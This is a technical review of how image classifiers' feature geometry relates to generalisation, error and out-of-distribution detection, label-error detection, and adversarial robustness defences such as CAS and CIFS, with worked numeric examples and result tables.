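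Suppose a network learns to tell animals from vehicles, and the feature vectors of horses and dogs differ along one direction. For the training task, this difference only adds spread within the animal class. Removing it lowers the dimension and radius of the class, so animals become easier to separate from vehicles. But a new head trained to tell horses from dogs would then lack the direction that separates them.

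Information can survive when the direction that carries it shrinks. If the difference between horses and dogs becomes ten times smaller and the other variation along the same direction does too, a probe with weights ten times larger makes exactly the same decisions. Compression does harm if the useful difference shrinks more than the noise, or if a weight penalty or too little training keeps the probe from learning such large weights. If the direction disappears completely, no probe weights can recover the information. Retraining the whole network, however, lets it draw again on what the earlier layers contain, which may be why the two sets of ImageNet weights ended up so close.

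The number and variety of the training classes should matter for the same reason. A network needs more directions to tell 60 classes apart than to tell two apart, so a new class is more likely to differ from the others along a direction the network has kept. This would explain why more training classes helped in the experiments of Galanti and colleagues even though the classes were less tightly grouped.

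Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues interpret low $D$ and $\Psi$ as overspecialisation. For instance, a network may recognise cows partly by the grass around them and fail when a cow stands on a beach. They did not test whether the networks with low values relied on such cues, so this explanation of the correlation is a hypothesis.

### Features and linear head can learn at different speeds

Test accuracy also depends on the linear head, which may make poor use of good features. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) tracked the features and the head separately in networks that show grokking, where training accuracy soon reaches 100% but test accuracy stays near chance until it rises steeply much later. The tasks were adding numbers modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and finding which 3 of 40 inputs determine the answer.

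$N_{\text{crit}}$ fell gradually from early in training. Roughly 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples, and 5% to 50% of its fall on test examples, came before the rise in test accuracy. The features were improving while test accuracy was still poor, which contradicts one explanation of grokking, that the features hardly change until test accuracy starts to rise. If that were so, $N_{\text{crit}}$ would have stayed level and then dropped. Han and colleagues saw a similar order of events in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where the training classes had begun to form tight groups while the network was still only memorising its examples.

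Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues argue that in the meantime the head learns too fast and fits the training examples. To support this, they measured how well the similarities between feature vectors match the labels. Before test accuracy rose, the match was much better for training examples than for test examples, and this gap later closed. The gap was much smaller in comparable networks without grokking. However, for a linear head this measure depends only on the feature vectors, so it shows the direction in which the features push the head, not the weights the head has learned.

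A comparison with linear probes tests the head more directly. The researchers re-examined an earlier case of grokking on MNIST, in which the network started with unusually large weights, trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 images and reached a test accuracy of only about 80%. Before test accuracy rose, the network was much more accurate on training images than on test images, while a probe on the same features had a far smaller gap, so the head had overfitted. The features were also getting worse, since probe accuracy was falling and $N_{\text{crit}}$ was rising. With ordinary starting weights and the full training set, test accuracy rose without the delay, the head did not overfit and the features did not get worse.

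They found a related pattern when some training labels were wrong and test accuracy fell for a time before recovering. Probes fitted to the correct labels were more accurate than the network, so its features held class information that the head was not using. While test accuracy fell, $N_{\text{crit}}$ rose, which means the classes were also becoming harder to separate. Neither problem appeared when all the labels were correct.

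## Do wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs leave a recognisable pattern?

People who use a classifier don't know the true label of a new image, so they can't calculate its margin. But they can compare its feature vector and logits with those of the training images. If wrong predictions produce a recognisable pattern in these numbers, a system can pass doubtful images to a person instead of classifying them.

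The network may misclassify an image of a class it was trained on, or it may receive an out-of-distribution input, which belongs to none of its classes. The standard warning sign for both is low confidence, meaning a low probability for the predicted class. Researchers often rate warning signs by AUROC, the chance that the sign is stronger for a randomly chosen mistake than for a randomly chosen correct prediction. For out-of-distribution inputs, AUROC instead compares a random unfamiliar input with a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect sign gives 100%.

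### Short vectors and unlikely features

Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, trained networks to output word embeddings, which are vectors that represent class names and are similar for words with related meanings. The loss depended only on the angle between the output and the correct embedding, so it did not reward long outputs. Misclassified examples still produced clearly shorter output vectors on average than correctly classified ones. Unfamiliar inputs also produced short vectors.

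Shalev and colleagues show the difference for misclassified examples only in a plot and don't measure how well length alone identifies errors. Their vectors are also network outputs, several layers after the point where an ordinary classifier would have its feature vector. In an ordinary classifier, length and confidence are partly the same signal, as explained earlier.

Another way to describe an unusual feature vector is to estimate how common such vectors are. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a Gaussian mixture to the feature vectors of the training images:

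$$p(h) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \pi_g\,\mathcal{N}(h;\, m_g, S_g) .$$

Each of the $G$ terms is a bell-shaped cloud with centre $m_g$, spread $S_g$ and share $\pi_g$ of the images. The fit doesn't use class labels. A vector far from all the clouds has a low likelihood $p(h)$.

Under a mixture of 100 clouds, misclassified CIFAR-100 test images tended to have lower likelihoods than correctly classified ones. A model of the raw pixels gave the two groups almost the same distribution of likelihoods. The network therefore produced unusual feature vectors for the misclassified images, even though the images themselves were not especially unusual. More flexible models of the features, including a second neural network, were worse than the mixture at detecting mistakes.

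However, Shao and colleagues found that the likelihood didn't detect mistakes better than confidence, measured by softmax probabilities after temperature scaling. The two did about equally well in a Wide ResNet with 80% accuracy, but confidence did better in a DenseNet with 73% accuracy. They suggest that the less accurate network was less overconfident, which made its probabilities more useful.

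They also tried to correct mistakes by moving each feature vector slightly towards a region of higher likelihood before classifying it. This corrected some predictions but made others wrong, and accuracy rose by at most about 0.6 percentage points. An unlikely feature vector is therefore a sign that the prediction may be wrong, but making the vector more typical seldom recovers the right class.

### Error rates tied to a single feature

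Likelihood reduces the whole feature vector to one number. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) looked instead for individual features whose values are associated with high error rates. They took the feature values from a second ResNet-50, trained to withstand adversarial examples, because people find such networks' features easier to recognise in pictures. The features therefore describe the images and need not be channels of the network that made the errors.

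The method first groups the images by true label or by predicted class. Within a group, it calculates how much knowing each feature reduces the uncertainty about whether a prediction is wrong, a quantity called mutual information. It then fits a decision tree using the 20 most informative features. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that splits the images into subgroups with different error rates. It has at most three questions in a row, so that people can read the result as a rule.

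One rule applies to images that a standard ResNet-50 classified as "syringe", 20.2% of which were misclassified. When feature 638 was below 0.2325, the error rate was 35.2%, and these images accounted for 49% of the errors. These figures imply that about 28% of the images met this condition and that the error rate among the rest was about 14%. The feature seems to respond to the measurement markings on a syringe, judging by the images that strongly activate it.

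| Group of images | Condition | What the feature seems to respond to | Error rate in the group | Error rate under the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted "syringe" | Feature 638 below 0.23 | Measurement markings | 20% | 35% |
| Predicted "Rhodesian ridgeback" | Feature 1634 below 1.38 | Dog collar | 21% | 32% |
| Labelled "tiger cat" | Feature 544 below 0.20 | Close-up of a face | 50% | 88% |
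| Labelled "maillot" (a swimsuit) | Feature 1364 above 0.71 | Water | 66% | 76% |

In most of the published conditions, the image lacks something common in the class. The swimsuit example shows that a high activation can also be associated with errors.

Such conditions are easier to find when images are grouped by label than when they are grouped by prediction. With grouping by label, a single question was enough to pick out a subgroup that had an error rate more than 10 points above the whole group's and contained more than 20% of the group's errors for 60% of the ImageNet classes. With grouping by prediction, the figure was only 21%.

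These are correlations, and a syringe without visible markings may also be small, blurred or partly hidden, any of which could cause the mistake. Singla and colleagues used ImageNet training images because each class has about 1,300 of them and only 50 validation images. They chose the conditions and measured the error rates on the same images, so the differences may be smaller on new ones.

### Does distance add anything to confidence?

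Since errors tend to have unusual features, it seems natural to combine a measure of unusualness with confidence. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested the simplest version of this on a ResNet-18 that classified 92.92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The distance score puts all 512 features on a common scale, using their means and standard deviations over correctly classified reference images, then measures how far an image lies from the centroid, or average, of the reference images in its predicted class.

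Gogulapati compared this distance with confidence and with entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. A logistic regression fitted on 1,000 separate images combined the scores into one. Gogulapati also examined how many predictions a system could accept while guaranteeing an error rate of at most 5% among them. The guarantee came from a statistical upper limit on the error rate, calculated from another 1,000 labelled images and made stricter to allow for 315 candidate rules.

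| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Test images accepted at the 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 92.3% | 8 | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 8 | 84.8% |
| Distance to centroid | 82.2% | 48 | 62.0% |
| Confidence and entropy | 92.4% | 8 | 84.8% |
| All three | 88.1% | 34 | 80.6% |

Misclassified images lay further from their centroid on average (0.71) than correctly classified ones (0.56). But adding the distance to the other two scores made the ranking worse. With only 250 images to calculate the guarantee, the system could still accept about 71% of the test images using confidence, but none using the distance or the three-way combination.

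Gogulapati proposes several explanations without testing them. The distance may mostly repeat the information in the confidence and otherwise add noise, and logistic regression doesn't directly optimise the ranking of errors. The study covers only one training run of one network on one dataset. The distance it uses ignores correlations between features, and Gogulapati doesn't claim that better distances would also fail.

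The geometry of the linear head suggests a further reason. In a fully collapsed network whose weights equal the centred class means, the lead of class $c$ over class $r$ is

$$z_c - z_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert h-\mu_r\rVert^2 - \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2\right),$$

so it depends on the distances to both class means. Take the earlier example with the cat mean at (1, 0) and the dog mean at (−0.5, 0.87). The point halfway between them has a squared distance of 0.75 from each, and the classes are tied. The point (−1, 1.73) has a squared distance of 1 from the dog mean but 7 from the cat mean, so dog leads by 3. A score based only on the distance to the predicted class would treat the second point as the more doubtful one.

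*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports a similar result from a much larger comparison, which tested many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four image collections. In both kinds of network, simple confidence scores computed from the softmax probabilities were the best at detecting misclassified images.

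### Choosing test images

Testers who have to label new images by hand want to see the misclassified ones first. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of ranking inputs for this purpose on 14 combinations of dataset and network, ten with images and four with text. It scores each ranking by how early the errors appear, with 1 as the best possible score.

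Their comparison includes distance-based surprise adequacy, which compares an input's distance from training examples of its predicted class with the distance between that class and others. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it scored 0.943, against 0.942 for confidence. It did better than confidence in six of the 14 combinations and worse in eight. A score based on the estimated density of the activations did worse than confidence in all 14. A well-chosen distance score can therefore match confidence, but these results give little reason to replace confidence with one.

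Liu and colleagues' own method uses neural collapse to choose among copies of the network saved at different points of training, but it doesn't measure where an input lies in feature space. For each copy, it calculates the standard deviation of the cosines between the class weight vectors, which would be zero in a perfect simplex. It starts with the final copy and repeatedly adds the one whose value differs most from those already selected, until it has 30. An input ranks high if its predicted probabilities vary between the selected copies and the final network's two highest probabilities are close together.

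This method averaged 0.909 over the 14 combinations, compared with 0.883 for confidence. Without the geometric selection of copies, it averaged 0.888. About two fifths of the gain from selection came from one combination, a transformer that classified film reviews. The selection rule favours copies that differ from one another rather than the most collapsed ones, so variety among the copies may explain part of the gain.

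### Finding wrong labels

Feature geometry has a clearer advantage when the labels are wrong. A network trained on mislabelled images may learn to give the wrong answer with high confidence, so its confidence can be a poor guide to the label errors. The features of a mislabelled image may still lie among those of its true class. In the experiments with wrong labels described earlier, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues also found class information in the features that the head wasn't using.

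Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, built on this idea with a method for two-class problems. It projects the averaged activations of the last hidden layer onto the line between the two class means and onto a few random directions. In this smaller space, it fits a Gaussian to each class, using a technique that limits the influence of outliers because some labels are wrong. The method repeats this ten times with new random directions, averages the results, and flags a label if the image is more than twice as likely under the other class as under its given one.

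Chaudhry and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels in several medical image datasets and trained networks on them. On chest X-rays, with a pretrained DenseNet, their method found 84.7% of the wrong labels, and 84.1% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Confident learning, a common method based on predicted probabilities, found 42.3% of the wrong labels, but 94.2% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

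Much of this difference comes from the thresholds the methods use to separate suspicious labels from acceptable ones. Across all possible thresholds, the two often performed similarly. But in another test, with 10% wrong labels, removing the images flagged by the geometric method and retraining a ResNet-50 cut the test error by 33.8%, compared with 6.2% for confident learning.

The method depends on good features. On a breast-scan dataset with only 546 training images, it found 7.4% of the wrong labels using the same kind of network. Its advantage also shrank when the networks started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Random label changes are probably easier to find than human errors, which tend to concentrate on ambiguous images.

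### Why unfamiliar inputs are different

Confidence is low near the boundary between two classes, where many ordinary mistakes occur. An unfamiliar input can end up anywhere in feature space, including deep inside the region of one class, where confidence is high. Comparing its features with those of the training data can then show that the input is unfamiliar when the logits don't.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the likelihood of the feature vector was mostly better than confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When networks trained on CIFAR-100 were tested with house numbers from SVHN, the likelihood had an AUROC of 95.7% in the DenseNet and 81.4% in the Wide ResNet, compared with 80.6% and 78.6% for calibrated confidence.

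The length of the output vectors in Shalev and colleagues' networks gave a similar result. With five embeddings per class, it separated unfamiliar SVHN images from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 74.1% for the confidence of an ordinary classifier. But it did slightly worse than confidence when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10. Shalev and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share some classes, such as trucks, so some of the CIFAR-10 images belonged to familiar classes.

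### How ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the activations

Another group of methods modifies the feature vector before computing the logits. The changes are meant to lower the scores of unfamiliar inputs relative to those of familiar ones. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare several of these methods. A common choice for the score itself is the energy score,

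$$S = \log \sum_c e^{z_c} ,$$

which is close to the largest logit when one class is well ahead. A high value counts as familiar.

ReAct is based on the observation that unfamiliar inputs often produce a few abnormally high activations, which lead to overconfident predictions. It replaces every activation above a limit $b$ with $b$, where $b$ is a percentile of the activations on training images.

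ASH removes the small activations instead. It sets every activation to zero unless it exceeds a chosen percentile of the same feature vector. The version called ASH-P stops there, while ASH-B replaces all the remaining activations with their average. ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where

$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

is the sum of all the original activations divided by the sum of those above the percentile. SCALE multiplies the whole vector by $e^r$ and removes nothing. It therefore keeps the direction of the vector, and with zero constants it can't change the predicted class.

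The cat photograph from the first section had the feature vector (4, 1, 0, 2) for fur, snout, wheels and shine. Suppose a photograph of a shiny violin gives (0, 0, 0.5, 5). With the same weights, the violin's logits are 2 for cat, 0 for dog and 5.5 for car. Let ReAct's limit be 3, and let ASH and SCALE use the 50th percentile, so that the two largest of the four activations lie above it.

For the cat, $Q$ is 7 and $Q_p$ is 6, so $r$ is about 1.17 and the multiplier $e^r$ is about 3.21. For the violin, both sums are 5.5, so $r$ is 1 and the multiplier is about 2.72.

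| Method | Cat vector | Cat score | Violin vector | Violin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1, 0, 2) | 5.13 | (0, 0, 0.5, 5) | 5.53 |
| ReAct | (3, 1, 0, 2) | 4.21 | (0, 0, 0.5, 3) | 3.61 |
| ASH-P | (4, 0, 0, 2) | 5.05 | (0, 0, 0.5, 5) | 5.53 |
| ASH-B | (3, 0, 0, 3) | 4.56 | (0, 0, 2.75, 2.75) | 5.51 |
| ASH-S | (12.8, 0, 0, 6.4) | 16.06 | (0, 0, 1.4, 13.6) | 14.95 |
| SCALE | (12.8, 3.2, 0, 6.4) | 16.06 | (0, 0, 1.4, 13.6) | 14.95 |

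With unmodified activations, the violin looks more familiar than the cat. ReAct reverses the order by capping the violin's one very high activation. ASH-S and SCALE reverse it by giving the cat a larger multiplier, because the cat's activity is spread over more channels. ASH-P and ASH-B leave the order wrong in this example.

### When the assumptions fail

SCALE works only if the largest activations make up a smaller share of the total for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. This condition comes from a theoretical model in which activations follow a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, whose negative part is set to zero. If $\mu/\sigma$ is higher for familiar inputs, there is a percentile at which scaling helps and removing activations hurts. If the ratio is lower, the effects are reversed.

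Guglielmo and Masana checked this condition in four standard test set-ups, all using ResNets with ReLU, and found that it failed in three. In those three, removing activations separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than scaling did over a wide range of percentiles.

A small change to the example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an unfamiliar input activates every channel about equally, with the vector (1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6). Its total is 7, the same as the cat's, and its original energy score is 3.11, so it correctly looks less familiar than the cat. But its two largest activations make up little more than half the total, so $r$ is 1.89 and the multiplier is 6.63. SCALE raises its score to 18.24, above the cat's 16.06, so the unfamiliar input now looks more familiar than the cat.

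The second problem arises when features have not passed through ReLU and can therefore be negative, which is common in newer networks. Guglielmo and Masana list ten accurate ImageNet networks, only two of which have features that are never negative. After ReLU, $Q$ can't be smaller than $Q_p$, so $r$ is at least 1 and scaling always enlarges the vector. But for the unrectified feature vector (4, 1, −4, −2), $Q$ is −1 and $Q_p$ is 5, so $r$ is −0.2 and SCALE shrinks the vector, multiplying it by 0.82.

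The table gives AUROC values, in per cent, for detecting unfamiliar inputs. RAS is Guglielmo and Masana's own method. ConvNeXt-B is a recent convolutional network without ReLU before its head, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 90.0 | 84.0 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
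| ReAct | 89.3 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| ASH-P | 89.5 | 85.4 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| ASH-B | 77.5 | 88.8 | 65.3 | 52.6 |
| ASH-S | 82.9 | 89.7 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 85.2 | 90.4 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| RAS | 90.2 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

On ResNet-50, SCALE is the best method. On CIFAR-10, it does worse than leaving the features alone, even though these features are rectified.

On the vision transformer, ASH-B performs close to chance, and the other two versions of ASH perform far below chance. An AUROC of 22% means that unfamiliar inputs usually received higher scores than familiar ones. Reversing the score would give 78%, but a user without examples of unfamiliar inputs could not know to reverse it.

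ASH-P also fails, although it doesn't use a multiplier, so removing activations is probably harmful in itself when features can be negative. In a ReLU network, the smallest activations are zero or close to it, so removing them changes little. In a vision transformer, the smallest activations are the most negative ones, which can affect the logits as much as the largest positive ones. For example, ASH-P would turn (4, 1, −4, −2) into (4, 1, 0, 0), removing one of the two activations with the largest magnitude.

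### Keeping only the order of the channels

Guglielmo and Masana's alternative, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), makes no assumption about the sign of the activations. It first sorts the activations of each training image by size, then averages across images at each rank to get a reference profile. For a new input, it replaces each activation with the reference value of the same rank.

Suppose the reference profile in the example is 4, 2, 1 and 0. The cat vector already has these values, so it stays the same. The even vector (1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6) becomes (4, 2, 1, 0), and its energy score rises from 3.11 to 4.31, still below the cat's 5.13. In the violin vector, the shine activation falls from 5 to 4 and the wheel activation rises from 0.5 to 2. The method raises some activations and lowers others, and Guglielmo and Masana found that each kind of change improved detection on its own.

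After the replacement, every feature vector contains the same set of values and therefore has the same length. Only the ranking of the channels differs between inputs. This ranking was enough for the best results in the table on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, so it carries much of the information about whether an input is familiar. The exact strengths of the channels' responses also matter in at least some networks, since SCALE and two versions of ASH did better on ResNet-50.

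RAS has no settings to tune, whereas the competing methods used optimised settings. People usually choose those settings using examples of unfamiliar images, which may not resemble the images the classifier receives later.

### Which score suits which network?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison suggests that no single score will be best everywhere. They divided the unfamiliar image collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned pictures. Their two measures are the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged as the system accepts more of them, and a variant of that average. Lower values are better on both.

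For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes did best on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. Scores based on the feature vector's position became more competitive as the images differed more from that data. This fits the idea that unfamiliar images resembling the training data lie close to class boundaries, as ordinary misclassified images do. For vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

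The ranking of the scores also depended on how far a network had collapsed. Scores based on class means or class boundaries did better when the classes were tight and the head's weights lined up with the means. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this to choose scores for a new network without using any unfamiliar images. They described each network by eight measures of collapse on its training data. They then used VGG-13 networks to learn how these measures related to which scores tended to do well, and applied the result to ResNet-18 networks.

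They judged each of the predictor's shortlists by its regret, the difference in the error measure between the best score on the shortlist and the best score available. The average regret was 55% to 80% lower than with the strongest single score used for every network. A user would still have to pick one score from the shortlist, and these figures assume the user picks the best one. The test covered only a transfer from one convolutional architecture to another.

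## What do adversarial examples do to the channel pattern?

Adversarial examples are photographs altered slightly so that a classifier switches to another class. Researchers can compare the same photograph before and after the change, which makes it easier to identify why its features changed than with an unfamiliar photograph, which differs from the training images in many ways at once. In most of the experiments below, no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference that a person barely notices.

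The pattern of channel activations must have changed too, since it is the linear head's only input. The experiments examine how the pattern changes and whether a network that counteracts the change becomes harder to fool.

### Adversarial training

An attack is a program that searches for the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. An attack can miss harmful changes, so each figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. When several attacks give different figures for one network, the lowest is the most informative. Most figures below come from PGD-20, a standard attack that refines the change in 20 steps, or from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks.

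The usual defence is adversarial training. Each training step first attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to image $x$, $\epsilon$ is the limit on the size of that change, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, a normally trained ResNet-18 classified none of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while an adversarially trained one classified 46.6% correctly. Adversarial training somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network classified 84.6% of them correctly, compared with 92.9% for the normally trained ResNet-18 in Gogulapati's study.

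### Higher and more even activations

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, once normally and once adversarially. They then compared the activations of the 512 channels in the penultimate layer for clean and attacked images.

In the normally trained networks, attacked images produced higher average activations than clean ones. Adversarial training narrowed this gap, mainly by lowering the activations of attacked images.

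They also counted how often each ResNet-18 channel was active for images of one class. A channel counted as active if its activation exceeded 1% of the largest among all 512 channels. Clean images activated some channels nearly always and others rarely. Attacked images activated the channels more evenly, with the rare ones active more often and the common ones less often. Adversarial training brought the counts for clean and attacked images closer together, but attacked images still activated many of the channels that clean images seldom did, roughly those ranked 350 to 500. The same held for house numbers from SVHN. Adversarial training also reduced the difference without removing it in a ResNet-152 tested on 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs.

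The second effect affects the predicted class more, because activity in channels that a class rarely uses changes the direction of the feature vector. Raising all activations by the same factor would change only the vector's length.

Part of the evenness may come from averaging. A normally trained network assigns nearly every attacked airplane image to some other class. Those misclassified as birds should activate bird channels, and those misclassified as ships should activate ship channels. Adding up the counts would give a fairly uniform profile even if each attacked image activated only a few channels. Bai and colleagues compared attacked images only with clean images of their original class, so their counts can't show how much of the evenness comes from averaging.

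### Channels for and against a class

How often a channel activates for a class doesn't show whether it raises or lowers that class's score. Yan and colleagues therefore sorted the channels by their weights in the linear head. In a normally trained ResNet-18, clean images mostly activated channels with positive weights for their class, while attacked images activated more of those with negative weights. In the doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, Yan (2022) adds that attacks weaken the channels that support the true class. Both changes lower the true class's logit.

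Adversarial training counteracted both changes, but about 150 channels with low or negative weights still responded much more strongly to attacked images than to clean ones.

It also protected some classes far better than others. Against PGD-20, robust accuracy was 69.0% for automobiles, 25.5% for deer and 16.7% for cats. The most active channels for automobiles tended to be those with the largest weights for that class, while the most active channels for cats ranked only between about 26th and 125th by weight. Yan and colleagues suggest that this poorer match makes cats easier to attack.

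The match is probably not the whole explanation, because the margin also depends on the rival class, and dogs are a close rival to cats. A small change may therefore be enough for an attack to succeed, even when the activations match the cat weights well.

A channel in an earlier layer has no fixed weight for each class, so researchers have to measure its effect. In *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) ran each test image through a normally trained network twice, once clean and once attacked. They then replaced a few channels in the clean run with the same channels from the attacked run and let the network finish.

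In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, replacing any one of the 16 first-layer channels lowered accuracy by at most 19 percentage points. Replacing the most harmful set of three lowered it by 98 points, but replacing most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect. In a larger network with 32 first-layer channels, trained on ten ImageNet classes, replacing some sets of four lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. The replacements create combinations of activations that no real image produces, but this can't be the main reason for the errors, since most replacements did little harm.

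The most harmful channels were largely the same for two other kinds of attack, but those attacks caused comparable damage only when Coppola and Lee replaced nearly all the channels. A few channels can therefore be enough to carry an attack through the network, but some attacks spread their effect across more channels.

### Multiplying channels by their importance

Bai and colleagues developed Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) to quieten the channels that attacks activate unnecessarily. They attach a small linear classifier to a late layer and train it together with the network. It receives the average activation of each channel and has a weight $M_{ck}$ for every class $c$ and channel $k$. The method uses these weights as measures of importance and multiplies each channel by the weight for one class:

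$$\tilde h_k = M_{ck}\,h_k .$$

During training, $c$ is the true class. When the network classifies a new image, the true class is unknown, so $c$ is the class that the added classifier predicts.

In their tests, CAS raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 against PGD-20 from 46.5% to 48.9%, and its accuracy on clean images from 84.3% to 86.8%. When they kept the added classifier but left out the multiplication, robust accuracy was only 44.2%, so the gain came from the multiplication. Robust accuracy was also lower, at 40.3%, when they placed the module after the second of the network's four blocks, probably because features at that depth contain too little information about the class.

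In plots of the features, classes were tighter and better separated with CAS. However, tight grouping of clean images doesn't guarantee robustness, as a later section explains.

### Trial predictions and masks

CAS needs to know the class in order to decide which channels matter, and knowing the class is the whole problem. Yan and colleagues tried to make their own method, CIFS, less dependent on a single guess. It works in three steps:

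1. A small added network makes a trial prediction from the activations of a layer.
2. The method calculates each channel's relevance $g_k$, the gradient described in the first section, for the sum of the two highest trial logits.
3. A function turns the relevances into a mask of non-negative numbers, and the network multiplies each channel by its number.

They compared three functions for the last step. Two of them are

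$$m_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10 g_k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_k = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}} .$$

The first, a sigmoid, acts as a switch, giving nearly 0 for clearly negative relevances and nearly 1 for clearly positive ones. The second, a softmax, also scales the channels in proportion to their relevance.

The cat photograph from the first section shows how the methods differ. Its feature vector is (4, 1, 0, 2) for fur, snout, wheels and shine. Suppose an attack changes this to (4, 2, 3, 2) and the trial classifier has the same weights as the head.

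| Treatment | Activations | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (4, 1, 0, 2) | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Attacked image | (4, 2, 3, 2) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Attacked, CAS | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Attacked, sigmoid mask from the top class | (4.0, 2, 1.5, 1) | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Attacked, sigmoid mask from the top two | (4, 2, 0, 2.0) | 5.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Attacked, softmax mask from the top two | (1.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4) | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

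The trial prediction for the attacked image is "dog". CAS therefore multiplies the channels by the dog weights, which preserves the mistake, and a mask based on the top class alone does the same. The top two classes are dog and cat. The wheel channel counts against cat and has no effect on dog, so its combined relevance is negative. Masks based on both classes suppress it, and the prediction returns to "cat". (In a real network, the head learns from the adjusted activations, so its weights would differ from those of the trial classifier.)

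The method can work this way only if the true class is among the top two. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the true class came first for 46.6% of the images attacked with PGD-20 and was among the top two for 71.7%. Robust accuracy with CIFS was 47.2% when the mask used one class, 51.2% with two and 49.9% with three.

Yan and colleagues used different masks to test the effects of suppressing opposing channels and scaling channels by relevance. The sigmoid mask, which only suppresses, raised robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.9%. The softmax mask, which does both, raised it to 51.2%. Accuracy for cats rose from 16.7% to 22.3%, still far below the average.

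These figures describe the networks at the end of training, and adversarially trained networks often become less robust in the later stages because they overfit. The gain looks much smaller if one takes each network at its most robust point:

| Network | PGD-20, end of training | PGD-20, best point | PGD-100, end of training | PGD-100, best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 46.6% | 50.6% | 44.7% | 49.5% |
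| With CAS | 45.3% | 47.7% | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| With CIFS | 51.2% | 51.9% | 48.7% | 49.8% |

Against PGD-100, the same attack with 100 steps, CIFS improved on adversarial training alone by only 0.3 percentage points at the best point in training. In a wider network, CIFS was worse at the best point, with 52.0% compared to 54.2% for adversarial training alone. CIFS therefore seems to help mostly by preventing the late decline, which stopping training earlier would also prevent. CIFS also lowered robust accuracy when combined with TRADES, another version of adversarial training.

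Yan and colleagues state as a limitation that they can give only an intuitive explanation of why adjusting the channels improves robustness.

### Attacks that include the added module

CAS reduces robust accuracy in the table above, although Bai and colleagues reported an improvement. The two groups attacked it differently. An attack on a network with CAS can target the final prediction, the added classifier's prediction, or both. Bai and colleagues used one fixed mixture of the two goals in their main tests, while Yan and colleagues tried many mixtures and reported the most damaging one for each method.

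When the attack ignored the added classifiers, the network with CAS classified 88.5% of the attacked images correctly, more than its 86.7% on clean images. A successful attack can't make a network more accurate, so the search was evidently failing to find harmful changes. When the attack concentrated on an added classifier, accuracy fell to 45.3%, below the 46.6% of the unmodified network. The example suggests that this happened because an attack that fools the added classifier also determines which channels the network strengthens.

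Not all the evidence counts against CAS. Bai and colleagues had also attacked the module alone and reported 48.0% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for adversarial training without it. The two groups trained separate networks, and the version Yan and colleagues attacked had two modules instead of one.

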